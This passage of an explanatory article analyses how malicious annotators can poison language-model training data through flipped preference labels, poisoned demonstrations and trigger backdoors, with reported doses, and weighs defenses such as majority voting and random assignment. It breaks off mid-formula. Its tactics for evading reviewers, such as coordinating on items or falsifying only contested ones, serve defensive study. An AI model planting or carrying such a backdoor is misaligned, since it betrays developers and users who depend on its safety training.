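# Redundant labels, reviewer tiers and audits as defenses against malicious annotators

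## How human labels enter training, and how few false ones do harm

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are exposed to it at several points because developers train them in stages and draw the data for each stage from a different place. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, much of it from the web. Developers then use a much smaller body of data to turn the model into a usable assistant. A good part of that data comes from annotators, who are paid workers or volunteers who produce labels or written answers for training. Each unit of their work is called an item.

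An annotator who wants to corrupt a model can submit false labels. To guard against this, developers can collect several labels for each item, assign items at random, have senior staff review the results, or audit a sample of each annotator's work. How strict these defenses need to be depends on how much of the data has to be false to change the model. In published experiments, that share ranges from 0.3% to more than 10%, and most of the variation has identifiable causes.

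### What training does with a label

A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model to make each word of that answer more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. An attacker who writes demonstrations therefore chooses the exact text that the model is trained to imitate.

A preference comparison gives the annotator much less freedom. The annotator sees a prompt and two answers, usually both from a model, and marks the better one. Developers most often use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides RLHF into four steps: the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations, collects comparisons, trains a reward model on them, and trains the language model to score highly on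 the reward model.

The reward model is a second model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the score of an answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula for the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z on prompt x:

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the collected labels as well as possible. A flipped label raises the worse answer's score and lowers the better answer's, and the formula has no term that distinguishes flipped labels from honest ones. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting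 too far from the starting model. Annotators take no part in this step, so a false label can reach the finished language model only through the scores.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(z)/π_ref(z)) ] )

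In this formula, y is the answer the annotator preferred, π(y) is the probability the model in training gives it, π_ref(y) is its probability under the frozen copy, and β is a constant the developer sets. Training lowers the loss by making y more probable and z less probable, each relative to the copy. A flipped label swaps y and z. Researchers class DPO as offline RLHF, meaning that all the comparisons come from a dataset the developer collected beforehand.

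### Careless, cheating and malicious annotators

A careless annotator reads too fast or misunderstands the guidelines, and makes scattered errors. A cheating annotator wants the pay without the work, and may click at random, always pick the answer on the left, or let a chatbot decide. This produces more errors, but they are not meant to change the model in any particular way. A malicious annotator does want a particular change in the model, and has a reason to do most of the job well, since good work keeps the account open. The sabotage rate, s, is the fraction of their own items that an attacker falsifies.

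How much harm bad labels do to a model depends heavily on which labels are bad. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons after flipping a small share of the labels. In one version they picked the pairs at random, which resembles carelessness. In another they used an analysis of the model's internal features to rank the pairs by how strongly each one taught the model to favor safe answers, then flipped those at the top. They scored each reward model on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The figures below are for a model with one billion parameters.

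| Share of labels flipped | Safety score, random pairs | Safety score, chosen pairs | Chat score, random pairs | Chat score, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Random flips changed the safety score by no more than a point, even at 5%. Deliberately chosen flips lowered it by nine points at just 0.5%. They barely changed the chat score, so a developer who looked only at general quality would have seen nothing wrong. Counting errors without checking where they fall would lead a developer to suspect the wrong annotators. In a model three times the size, chosen flips also lowered the safety score, from 94.9 to 86.9 at 0.5% and to 75.1 at 5%.

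Some malicious annotators want to do general damage, making the model less safe, less accurate or less useful. Others want a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called the trigger. The developer's tests tend to reveal general damage, but they miss a backdoor unless the testers happen to use the trigger. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned as much as 10% of a dataset to create a backdoor, the resulting reward models kept their accuracy on ordinary test prompts. Still other attackers fall in between, trying to promote one particular answer, product or opinion without using a trigger.

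In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) list ordinary ways for an attacker to corrupt preference labels: sign up on a crowdwork platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, take a job with an outsourcing firm, bribe existing annotators, or infect an annotator's computer. They add that a preference has no correct answer to check it against, so a reviewer may mistake a poisoned label for an unusual taste.

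### Leak rate and the running example

A poisoned item is one whose label or text somebody deliberately falsified to change the trained model. The leak rate is the fraction of items accepted after all checks that are poisoned, and every defense against malicious annotators is meant to lower it. Honest mistakes do not count toward the leak rate. They also do harm, but the random flips above suggest that it is different and usually milder.

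Suppose a developer hires 1,000 annotators to label 100,000 preference comparisons, 100 each. Twenty of the annotators are attackers, so the malicious share, f, is 2%. If the developer collects one label per comparison and checks none of them, the attackers control 2,000 of the labels.

The leak rate is f × s. If attackers falsify everything, it is 2%. If they falsify a quarter of their work, 25 items each, it is 0.5%, or 500 poisoned items, and each attacker still has 75 honest labels to show anyone who checks. In *SAFER*, flipping about that many labels in a dataset of almost the same size lowered the reward model's safety score by nine points.

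Real projects can be more exposed than this. Wu and colleagues cite an open safety dataset for which only 70 annotators produced roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs. Four attackers among them could have poisoned nearly 6% of the dataset.

### Doses that corrupt a reward model

The smallest effective share of flipped labels in this literature comes from the same paper. Wu and colleagues took a dataset of 30,000 safety comparisons and tried to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest, or to demote the one it scored highest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90 of them, achieved a 100% success rate in both directions, with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost. They attribute the result to the many identical or near-identical answers in the dataset, which allow a small number of flips to cover most of the training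 data about the target. The same methods did worse elsewhere. In two of three simulated robot-control tasks, promotion succeeded only slightly more than half the time with 10% of the labels flipped.

Rando and Tramèr studied a broader attack, meant to make a model comply with any harmful request that contains a secret trigger. The attacker is an annotator who writes prompts as well as judging answers, and who puts the trigger in some prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one. With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, 212 in all, the reward model's accuracy at scoring the safe answer above the harmful one fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. At 4% it fell to about 30%, and poisoning more than 5% had little further effect. The choice of trigger made no real difference. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable, though they caution that only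 tests on larger models could settle whether size matters.

These doses look similar, but some are harder for an annotator to deliver than others. In *SAFER* the attacker ranks the whole dataset and flips the most damaging pairs. The twenty attackers in the running example can flip only the pairs they receive. If items are assigned at random, they will hold about 10 of the 500 most damaging pairs. They can still flip the most damaging 500 of their own 2,000, but those will come from roughly the top quarter of the dataset instead of the top half a percent. The harm would presumably fall between the two safety columns in the table, but nobody has measured where. The nearest evidence is a test in which Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and change only part of the data. The attack's success declined fairly slowly as that part shrank, but they tested it on robot control and video games, not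 language.

This restriction weakens a trigger attack much less. Rando and Tramèr compared poisoning random conversations with poisoning only the most harmful ones and found the two almost equally effective. The attacker adds the trigger, so they don't need particular items, but they do need control over the prompt. In the Anthropic dataset Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers, and they note that giving these jobs to different people could make the process more robust. A developer who supplies the prompts prevents the attack in the form they tested.

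### What reaches the finished model

To plant a broad backdoor, an attacker must corrupt the language model as well as the reward model, and the language model is harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr found that the attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons for the trigger to work in the language model trained against the reward model, ten times the share needed to corrupt the reward model itself. The attacker labels nothing during reinforcement learning, so the poison has to pass through the reward model's scores for answers the attacker never saw. The 5% figure depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts in this step. A smaller share was enough when the models trained for more passes over the data, or when the attacker confined the poison to one harmful topic.

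Attackers need fewer false labels when their aim is narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained a language model against their poisoned reward model, it chose the attacker's answer to a given prompt 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5%, compared with under 1% of the time without the attack. Teaching a model one answer to one prompt is a much smaller task than teaching it to obey every harmful request, which is probably why the two papers differ by a factor of five in the share of labels poisoned.

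RankPoison, an early attack that Wang and colleagues published in *RLHFPoison* (2024), tried to change the length of a model's answers. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues repeated the attack in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), using DPO on three models and two large datasets. Flipping 5% of the labels made answers 25% to 163% longer. Length is harmless and was chosen because it is easy to measure, but the result shows that an attacker who can only set labels can change the finished model's general behavior.

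They then asked whether the attacker could get the same effect with fewer flips. A typical reward model represents each answer as a few thousand numbers, called features, and computes a score from them. When a dataset has many more comparisons than there are features, different sets of flips can lead to the same scores, so the attacker can look for the smallest set. On a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, this reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13%, with no consistent loss of effect. On one of about 161,000, it reduced the number by 20% to 30% but also weakened the attack, in one case by half. At best, an attacker who would have flipped 5% of the labels could flip 3.5% instead. On a dataset of fewer than 4,000 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of flips at all.

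DPO trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a reward model in between, so poisoned labels affect it more directly. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in 2024 that poisoning only 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in DPO-trained models. By contrast, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a weaker effect when 10% of the pairs had a preferred answer with a negative stance toward AI. After DPO, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% of the time on a Qwen model. Both models had learned to favor the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, yet they seldom produced that stance on new prompts. The paper attributes this to DPO training the gap in likelihood between two answers without directly making the preferred one likely. The training was also light, with a single pass that changed only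 a small set of added weights. A low dose may be enough to plant a trigger but not an opinion, though two results on different models cannot settle this.

### When the attacker writes the text

An attacker who can write demonstrations or inject answers has more control than one who can only flip labels. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested an attacker who adds poisoned pairs to the dataset instead of relabeling existing ones. In one of its two datasets, the attacker added 2,000 pairs, which made up 4.6% of the preference data and, because developers also fine-tune on preferred answers, 2.3% of the demonstrations. Kusaka and colleagues class this as a strong adversary and consider an annotator who can only set labels the more realistic threat. That is a fair judgment for comparison work, but it does not help a developer who pays people to write answers.

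For demonstrations alone, a very small number of poisoned examples can be enough. Rando and Tramèr cite work by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which around 100 poisoned examples planted a backdoor during instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor was narrow, such as a negative tone toward one chosen subject. One annotator in the running example delivers 100 items, so if those items were demonstrations, a single attacker could supply all the poisoned examples needed.

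Later preference training may not remove such poison. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples of step-by-step reasoning, then applied DPO with 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. DPO weakened the attack, which still succeeded more than half the time, and also removed some of the model's useful reasoning skill.

The best-known result on how few poisoned examples can do harm comes from pretraining, where an attacker publishes text and waits for developers to collect it, with no annotator involved. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. This does not show that 250 false preference labels would do the same. Poisoned demonstrations are more similar to poisoned documents,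 because in both cases the model learns to imitate text that the attacker wrote.

### Why theory points to larger doses

Mathematical work on comparison data suggests that attacks get harder as the dataset grows. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies label flips against DPO in a simplified setting, log-linear policies, where a model's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. Here each flip shifts the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model, by a fixed amount that the attacker can compute in advance. To bring the model to a chosen target, the attacker must find flips whose shifts add up to cancel the clean data's pull away from that target. Each flip contributes at most 2β, so cancelling a pull of strength G takes at least G / (2β) flips.

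The pull is a sum over all the comparisons in the dataset, so for a fixed target it generally grows as the developer collects more honest data, and the minimum number of flips grows too. Nika and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for an attacker who adds new pairs. As Yang and colleagues summarize it, the number of poisoned pairs must rise in proportion to the size of the original dataset. If this is right, the danger should be measured by the percentage of the data that is poisoned, since an attacker would need twice as many poisoned pairs for a dataset twice as large.

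Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of K flips can reach the target, whatever method the attacker uses. Roughly, an attack is impossible when the pull is strong and the available flips are weak or point in scattered directions. These conditions must be checked for a particular target, and a developer who does not know the attacker's target cannot check every possible one. Yang and colleagues' experiments leave open how often an attack is feasible in practice, because the researchers built a feasible attack into the data, hiding 7 flips among 50 comparisons in one case and 10 among 401 in another. The algorithms recovered the planted flips in the smaller case, and retraining moved the model clearly away from its clean version.

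The same team studied defenses in Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their main experiment flips 30% of 160,000 comparisons, a level they call "not an estimate of real-world attack prevalence". On three datasets, their training methods clearly helped when the attacker controlled 20% to 30% of the labels, but at lower levels the distortion from the defense could exceed the damage from the attack. This is in some tension with the reports of serious harm at 0.5%.

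Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of a successful attack. The theory covers how much poison it takes to bring the whole model to a specified target, or how far the model's behavior moves on average. An attacker who promotes one answer, or wants one trigger to work, can succeed while the average hardly moves. The theory also covers a much simpler model than the ones people use, and its lower bounds don't establish whether a given target requires 20% poison or 0.2%. It gives a reason to doubt that a small, fixed number of false comparisons could corrupt a dataset of any size, but it doesn't show that a dataset with 2% false comparisons is safe.

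### Nobody had to get past a reviewer

In all the experiments on comparisons and demonstrations described here, the researchers altered the dataset themselves. Rando and Tramèr explain that hiring annotators and running the whole process would have cost too much, so they edited an existing public dataset, and the others also worked on stored data. No second annotator voted on a flipped label, no senior reviewer read it, and no audit selected it for inspection. The doses therefore represent poison that has already reached the final dataset, and the experiments do not show how many attackers it would take to get it there.

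The conversion is easy when each item gets one label and nobody checks it, and this is the best case for the attacker. The last column below shows how many of the 1,000 annotators would have to be attackers who falsify every label they give.

| Leak rate | Reported effect | Source | Attackers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | One chosen answer rises to the top of a reward model's scores | Wu and colleagues | 3 |
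| 0.5% | A reward model loses nine points on safety | Shi and colleagues | 5 |
| 0.5% | A trigger cuts a reward model's accuracy from 75% to 44% | Rando and Tramèr | 5 |
| 1% | The finished model picks one chosen answer 93% of the time | Wu and colleagues | 10 |
| 5% | A trigger for any harmful request survives into the finished model | Rando and Tramèr | 50 |
| 5% | Answers grow by 25% to 163% | Kusaka and colleagues | 50 |

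The twenty attackers in the running example are enough for the first four rows but far too few for the last two. For the rows that depend on hand-picked items, the count is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes that those items happen to be assigned to the attackers. Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many annotators, each with a small share, and collecting many responses to every query so that the majority decides.

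## Several independent labels for each item

A developer can limit the influence of any one annotator by having several people label the same item. Redundancy, k, is the number of independent labels the developer collects for each item. Under a majority vote, the developer keeps the label that more than half of the annotators gave, and uses an odd k to prevent ties between two answers. If honest annotators always agreed, a lone attacker would lose every vote, and attackers could change an item's result only by supplying a majority of its labels. An item with a majority of labels from attackers is called a captured item.

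### The chance that attackers hold the majority

Suppose the platform draws three annotators at random for each comparison. (The arithmetic below fails if annotators pick their own items.) Attackers capture the comparison if they are two or three of the people drawn. The one honest annotator can be in any of three positions, so

P(captured, k = 3) = 3f²(1 − f) + f³, or about 3f² when f is small

With five labels per item, attackers must supply at least three to win the majority vote. There are ten ways to choose three labels from five, so if a small fraction f of annotators are attackers, their chance of winning is about 10f³. In general, the chance is roughly proportional to f raised to the number of votes needed to win.

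In the running example, f is 2%, so these formulas give 118 captured comparisons out of 100,000 at k = 3 and 8 at k = 5. The exact counts are slightly lower because nobody labels the same item twice. Once one of the 20 attackers is assigned to an item, only 19 of the other 999 annotators are attackers. The table gives exact counts for the running example and for two workforces with more attackers.

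| Malicious share | Captured at k = 1 | Captured at k = 3 | Captured at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 113 | 7 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,778 | 837 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,371 | 5,746 |

When 2% of annotators are malicious, three labels per item reduce the leak rate to 0.11%, which is below every dose that did harm in the label-flipping experiments. The rate would be lower still if each attacker falsified only a quarter of their items, without coordinating. Two attackers assigned the same item would then both falsify it one time in sixteen, poisoning about 7 of the 113 captured items.

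Collecting three labels for each comparison requires 300,000 labels instead of 100,000. The developer can reduce this number by requesting a third label only when the first two differ, because a third label cannot change the result once two annotators agree. If honest annotators always agreed, the first two labels would differ on about 4% of the comparisons.

Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which use idle time on strangers' computers, faced the same problem when some volunteers sent back false results. In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta considered a system that hands out each piece of work until m results match. He gave its error rate as roughly (cf)^m, with c between 1.7 and 4. This range follows from the formulas above. In a two-way choice, waiting for two matching votes is the same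 as taking the majority of three, which has an error rate of about 3f², or (1.73f)². Waiting for three is the same as taking the majority of five, which has an error rate of about 10f³, or (2.15f)³. As m grows, c approaches 4.

Each further match therefore multiplies the error by roughly cf. With 2% attackers this factor is small, so each added match removes most of the remaining error, but with 20% attackers it can be as high as 0.8, in which case an added match removes only a fifth. Sarmenta calls voting "very inefficient" at large f. He estimates that reaching an error rate of one in a million with 20% saboteurs would take more than 32 times the original work, and he found that combining voting with checks on individual workers took far less.

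His calculation relies on honest computers returning the same answer to the same problem. Honest annotators often don't.

### What happens when honest annotators disagree

Honest accuracy, p, is the chance that an honest annotator gives the label the developer intends. Suppose that p is 0.75 for every annotator on every comparison and that their mistakes are independent. Without any attackers, a single label is wrong 25% of the time. The majority of three labels is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens 15.6% of the time.

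When each comparison gets one label, attackers who always give the wrong label add errors only where an honest annotator would have been right, which is a fraction fp of all comparisons. In the running example, the attackers label 2,000 comparisons, but honest annotators would have got 500 of those wrong anyway, so the attackers add 1,500 wrong labels.

With three labels per comparison, the attackers give three times as many labels, or 3f per item. Each one decides the outcome only if the other two annotators split, and two honest annotators split with probability 2p(1 − p). As before, the attacker does extra harm only where an honest annotator would have been right, which brings in another factor of p:

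extra wrong labels at k = 3 ≈ 3f × 2p(1 − p) × p = fp × 6p(1 − p)

Moving from one label to three therefore multiplies the number of wrong labels that attackers add by 6p(1 − p). This formula ignores items with two attackers, so it holds for small f. At p = 0.75 the factor is 1.125, so attackers have slightly more influence over the final dataset with three labels than with one, even though the extra labels remove more than a third of the honest errors. In the running example, the attackers' contribution rises from 1,500 wrong labels to about 1,700, whereas the calculation with perfectly agreeing annotators gave 113.

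The break-even point, where 6p(1 − p) equals 1, is an honest accuracy of about 0.79. With five labels, the factor is 30p²(1 − p)² and the break-even point is about 0.76.

| Honest accuracy | Honest errors at k = 1, 3 and 5 | Attackers' added errors at k = 3, relative to k = 1 | Attackers' added errors at k = 5, relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35%, 28%, 24% | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 0.75 | 25%, 16%, 10% | 1.13 | 1.05 |
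| 0.85 | 15%, 6%, 3% | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 5%, 0.7%, 0.1% | 0.29 | 0.07 |

A developer rarely knows p, because that would require knowing the right answers. How often two annotators disagree is easier to measure. For honest annotators that rate is 2p(1 − p), so the factor for three labels is three times the disagreement rate. Three labels therefore reduce the attackers' influence only when honest annotators agree with each other on more than two-thirds of the items.

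All of this assumes that the items are equally hard, and they aren't. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), for example, crowd workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts than on clear ones. Suppose half the comparisons are obvious to everyone and the other half are coin flips. Average accuracy is still 75%, but honest errors stay at 25%, because a majority vote among people who are guessing is no more accurate than a single guess. The errors added by attackers fall by about half, and nearly all the rest are on the contested comparisons, where three labels help the attackers more than one would. If two answers are contested because they are equally good, a flipped label may do little harm. If they are contested because they answer a hard safety question, the attackers have the most influence where the developer most needs careful judgment.

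### How often annotators agree in practice

Agreement rates in recent datasets fall on both sides of the two-thirds threshold. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images, and any two of them agreed 83.8% of the time when both picked a winner. Under the equal-hardness formula, three labels per item would cut attackers' influence on that dataset by about half. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, so three labels would increase attackers' influence by about a third.

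People also sometimes change their own judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but people with different tastes would presumably agree with each other even less often.

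MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, has four labels per comparison, two from crowd workers and two from screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of those disagreements are between a preference and a tie, so the figure overstates how often experts picked opposite winners. On the 2,885 comparisons where both experts agreed and both crowd workers agreed, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Collecting more labels from one group would not remove that difference. It would only establish more firmly what that group prefers, which may not be the label the developer intends.

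Jha also found that the two groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models, because the differences averaged out. But a reward model trains on each label separately, so a developer cannot conclude from stable overall results that the individual labels are sound.

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets, partly because their developers discarded conflicting labels before measuring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, with three to five independent annotators for each comparison. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.890. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating kappa, the team kept only the three labels on each item that agreed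 most closely and dropped items where even those three were far apart.

Such filtering can have a large effect, as an earlier dataset in the same series shows. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa for helpfulness ratings of 0.465 at first, 0.706 after the team removed outlying labels and annotators it distrusted, and 0.791 after further filtering. On MultiPref, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated 0.268 using all four labels.

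Many projects collect only one label per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on MultiPref but kept only one of the four labels for each comparison, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognizing emotions, supplies two training sets of preferences, one with 574 comparisons labeled by majority vote and one with 2,096 labeled by a single annotator. With a fixed budget, collecting more labels per item means labeling fewer items.

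### Why a dissenting vote is weak evidence of malice

Collecting several labels also shows the developer who disagrees with whom, but dissent alone is a poor reason to suspect an annotator, because honest disagreement produces far more split votes than sabotage does. At p = 0.75, three honest annotators split two to one on 56% of comparisons, which would be around 56,000 in the running example. The attackers supply at least one label on only about 5,900. A single split also doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) discusses a dataset of hateful and offensive posts with three labels each, and points out that a two-to-one vote may reflect a real difference of view or one annotator misreading the post.

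Long records are more informative. With three labels per item, each annotator in the running example labels 300 comparisons. An honest annotator would be outvoted on about 56 of them. An attacker who falsifies everything would be outvoted on about 169, which would be easy to notice. An attacker who falsifies a quarter of their work would be outvoted on about 84, but so would an honest annotator with an accuracy of 56%, and a workforce of 1,000 may well include many such people.

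An attacker can do even better by falsifying only contested items. When the other two annotators disagree, the attacker's vote decides the majority, and the outvoted honest annotator is recorded as the dissenter.

Removing unreliable annotators can also change what a model learns from the data. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied among prompts about the same kind of harm, and compared this with the variation among random groups of prompts that person had rated. They then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of the prompts.

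That figure may be too high. In the appendix, the outcome changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the vote included only the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when it included only the less consistent half. Only the sum of the two counts comes close to the headline figure. Even 11% is a large change for a step that a developer might regard as routine cleaning.

The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. An honest but inconsistent annotator therefore tends to err on the permissive side, as would an attacker who wanted the model to tolerate harmful requests. Some individual inconsistencies would look like sabotage to any reviewer. For example, one person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and a zero to a reworded version of the same request. The annotators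 did not divide into reliable and unreliable groups, and age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent.

Statistical models can weight each vote by the annotator's estimated reliability. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) reports that this raised accuracy from 71% to 78% in a simulated crowd that included adversaries. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can also learn to reverse a hostile annotator's labels, as long as most annotators are reliable.

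Rules that discard disputed items also let an attacker delete an item, though not choose its label. MER 2026 kept only the test comparisons on which its three annotators reached consensus, which left 380 of 1,000. The HelpSteer3 team dropped any comparison that even one annotator marked as having no valid answer. With three labels per comparison, the twenty attackers in the running example could remove any of the roughly 5,900 comparisons they see, and with five labels, any of about 9,600. They could reduce the number of examples that teach a model to refuse a certain kind of request. Rejecting everything would soon attract attention, but an annotator might go unnoticed by rejecting only comparisons on a chosen topic. The poisoning experiments in the previous section flipped or added labels, so they don't show how much harm selective deletion would do.

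### Mistakes that annotators share

Majority voting cancels out errors only if annotators make them independently. If something leads most annotators toward the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win. On an item that 60% of honest annotators get wrong, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three labels is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

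Extra labels lose value even when annotators' errors are only partly correlated. If any two annotators' errors have a correlation of ρ, k labels carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three labels are worth one and a half. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that shared working conditions could correlate errors, for example if annotators on the same project are all under strain and begin to favor the same kinds of answers. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it.

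Annotators who rely on chatbots are a more immediate concern. Suppose 30% of annotators let the same chatbot decide. If the platform draws three annotators at random, at least two of them will be using it on 21.6% of the comparisons, and its choice will win those regardless of the third person's label. Even if none of these annotators is malicious, the chatbot's biases would enter the dataset with what looks like independent confirmation. For example, GPT-4 has a well-known tendency to prefer its own answers, which Wang and colleagues note in explaining why they used human annotators. They also prohibited annotators from using language models, though this is difficult to enforce.

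There is good evidence that crowd workers use chatbots for writing tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen answers they believed a language model wrote. The paper also cites earlier estimates that roughly a third of crowd workers use such tools for writing. It is less clear how many use them to choose between two answers. Choosing takes less effort than writing, so workers may be less tempted to use a chatbot, but a choice also has no prose style that could reveal they used one.

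An annotator who only sees a model's suggested label may still become more likely to choose it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labeled texts while seeing a model's suggested labels. One label, the rarest of its kind among unaided annotators, became nearly five times as common when annotators saw GPT's suggestions. A developer who adds such suggestions to the annotation tool to save time may make annotators' errors more alike.

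Checking for agreement may not expose chatbot use. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found that GPT-4's labels could share more information with human labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. By that measure, an annotator who copies GPT-4 looks excellent. A rule that keeps the three closest labels out of five could make matters worse, because labels copied from the same chatbot will be the closest.

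Annotators can also share a blind spot without sharing a tool. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems for testing coding models, and several software developers screened each problem before its release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and reported that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed to solve, which made up 27.6% of the set, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the set would be flawed. Reviewers probably missed these flaws because a bad test looks reasonable to anyone who has the expected solution in mind, and several reviewers can easily have the same solution in mind. These were honest mistakes, but an attacker who knows what reviewers tend to overlook could deliberately submit false work that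 they would miss.

### Why demonstrations cannot simply be outvoted

Majority voting needs answers that match. When three honest people choose between two answers, at least two must agree, but when they each write a reply to the same prompt, they will produce three different texts and no majority. Written answers that match closely are a bad sign, because they may come from a chatbot. Of the 44 researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had seen chatbot-written answers, about a third named high similarity between workers' answers as a clue.

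If a developer collected three demonstrations for every prompt and trained on all of them, the malicious share would not fall, because 20 attackers out of 1,000 annotators would still write 2% of the demonstrations. The two honest answers would push the model away from the malicious answer on ordinary requests, but they would do little to counter a trigger phrase that appears only in the attacker's text.

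Another option is to collect three demonstrations for each prompt and ask other annotators to choose the best. This choice is a comparison, so the arithmetic above applies to the votes. But the voters judge quality, and honest voters may choose an attacker's answer because it is helpful and polished, even if it also contains a trigger, a false detail or a slant toward some product. If the attackers write as well as everyone else, their answers win a third of the comparisons they enter, and about 2% of the chosen demonstrations are theirs, the same share as without the vote. If they write better than everyone else, they can win nearly every comparison they enter. Their share then rises to almost 6%, because collecting three demonstrations puts at least one attacker on more prompts.

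Comparison work can include writing of this kind. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked pairs of responses and could also be asked to rewrite low-quality responses according to guidelines. A developer can have several annotators rank the same pair and take a vote, but each rewritten response is one person's text. Somebody has to read it specifically to check for harmful content.

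## Random assignment and coordinated attackers

The small numbers of captured items calculated above, 113 with three labels per comparison and 7 with five, depend on the platform assigning workers to items at random. On some crowdwork platforms, workers instead browse the open tasks and choose their own. Attackers can then coordinate to label the same items, and paying for more labels per item makes the problem worse.

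### What attackers gain by choosing their items

With three labels per comparison, each annotator in the running example supplies 300 labels, and the 20 attackers supply 6,000. Capturing a comparison takes two labels, so attackers who can choose their work put exactly two on each target and capture 6,000 / 2 = 3,000 comparisons. With five labels per comparison, each annotator supplies 500 labels, and the attackers supply 10,000. They now need three labels per target, so they capture 10,000 / 3, or 3,333 comparisons.

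For N items, the general formula is

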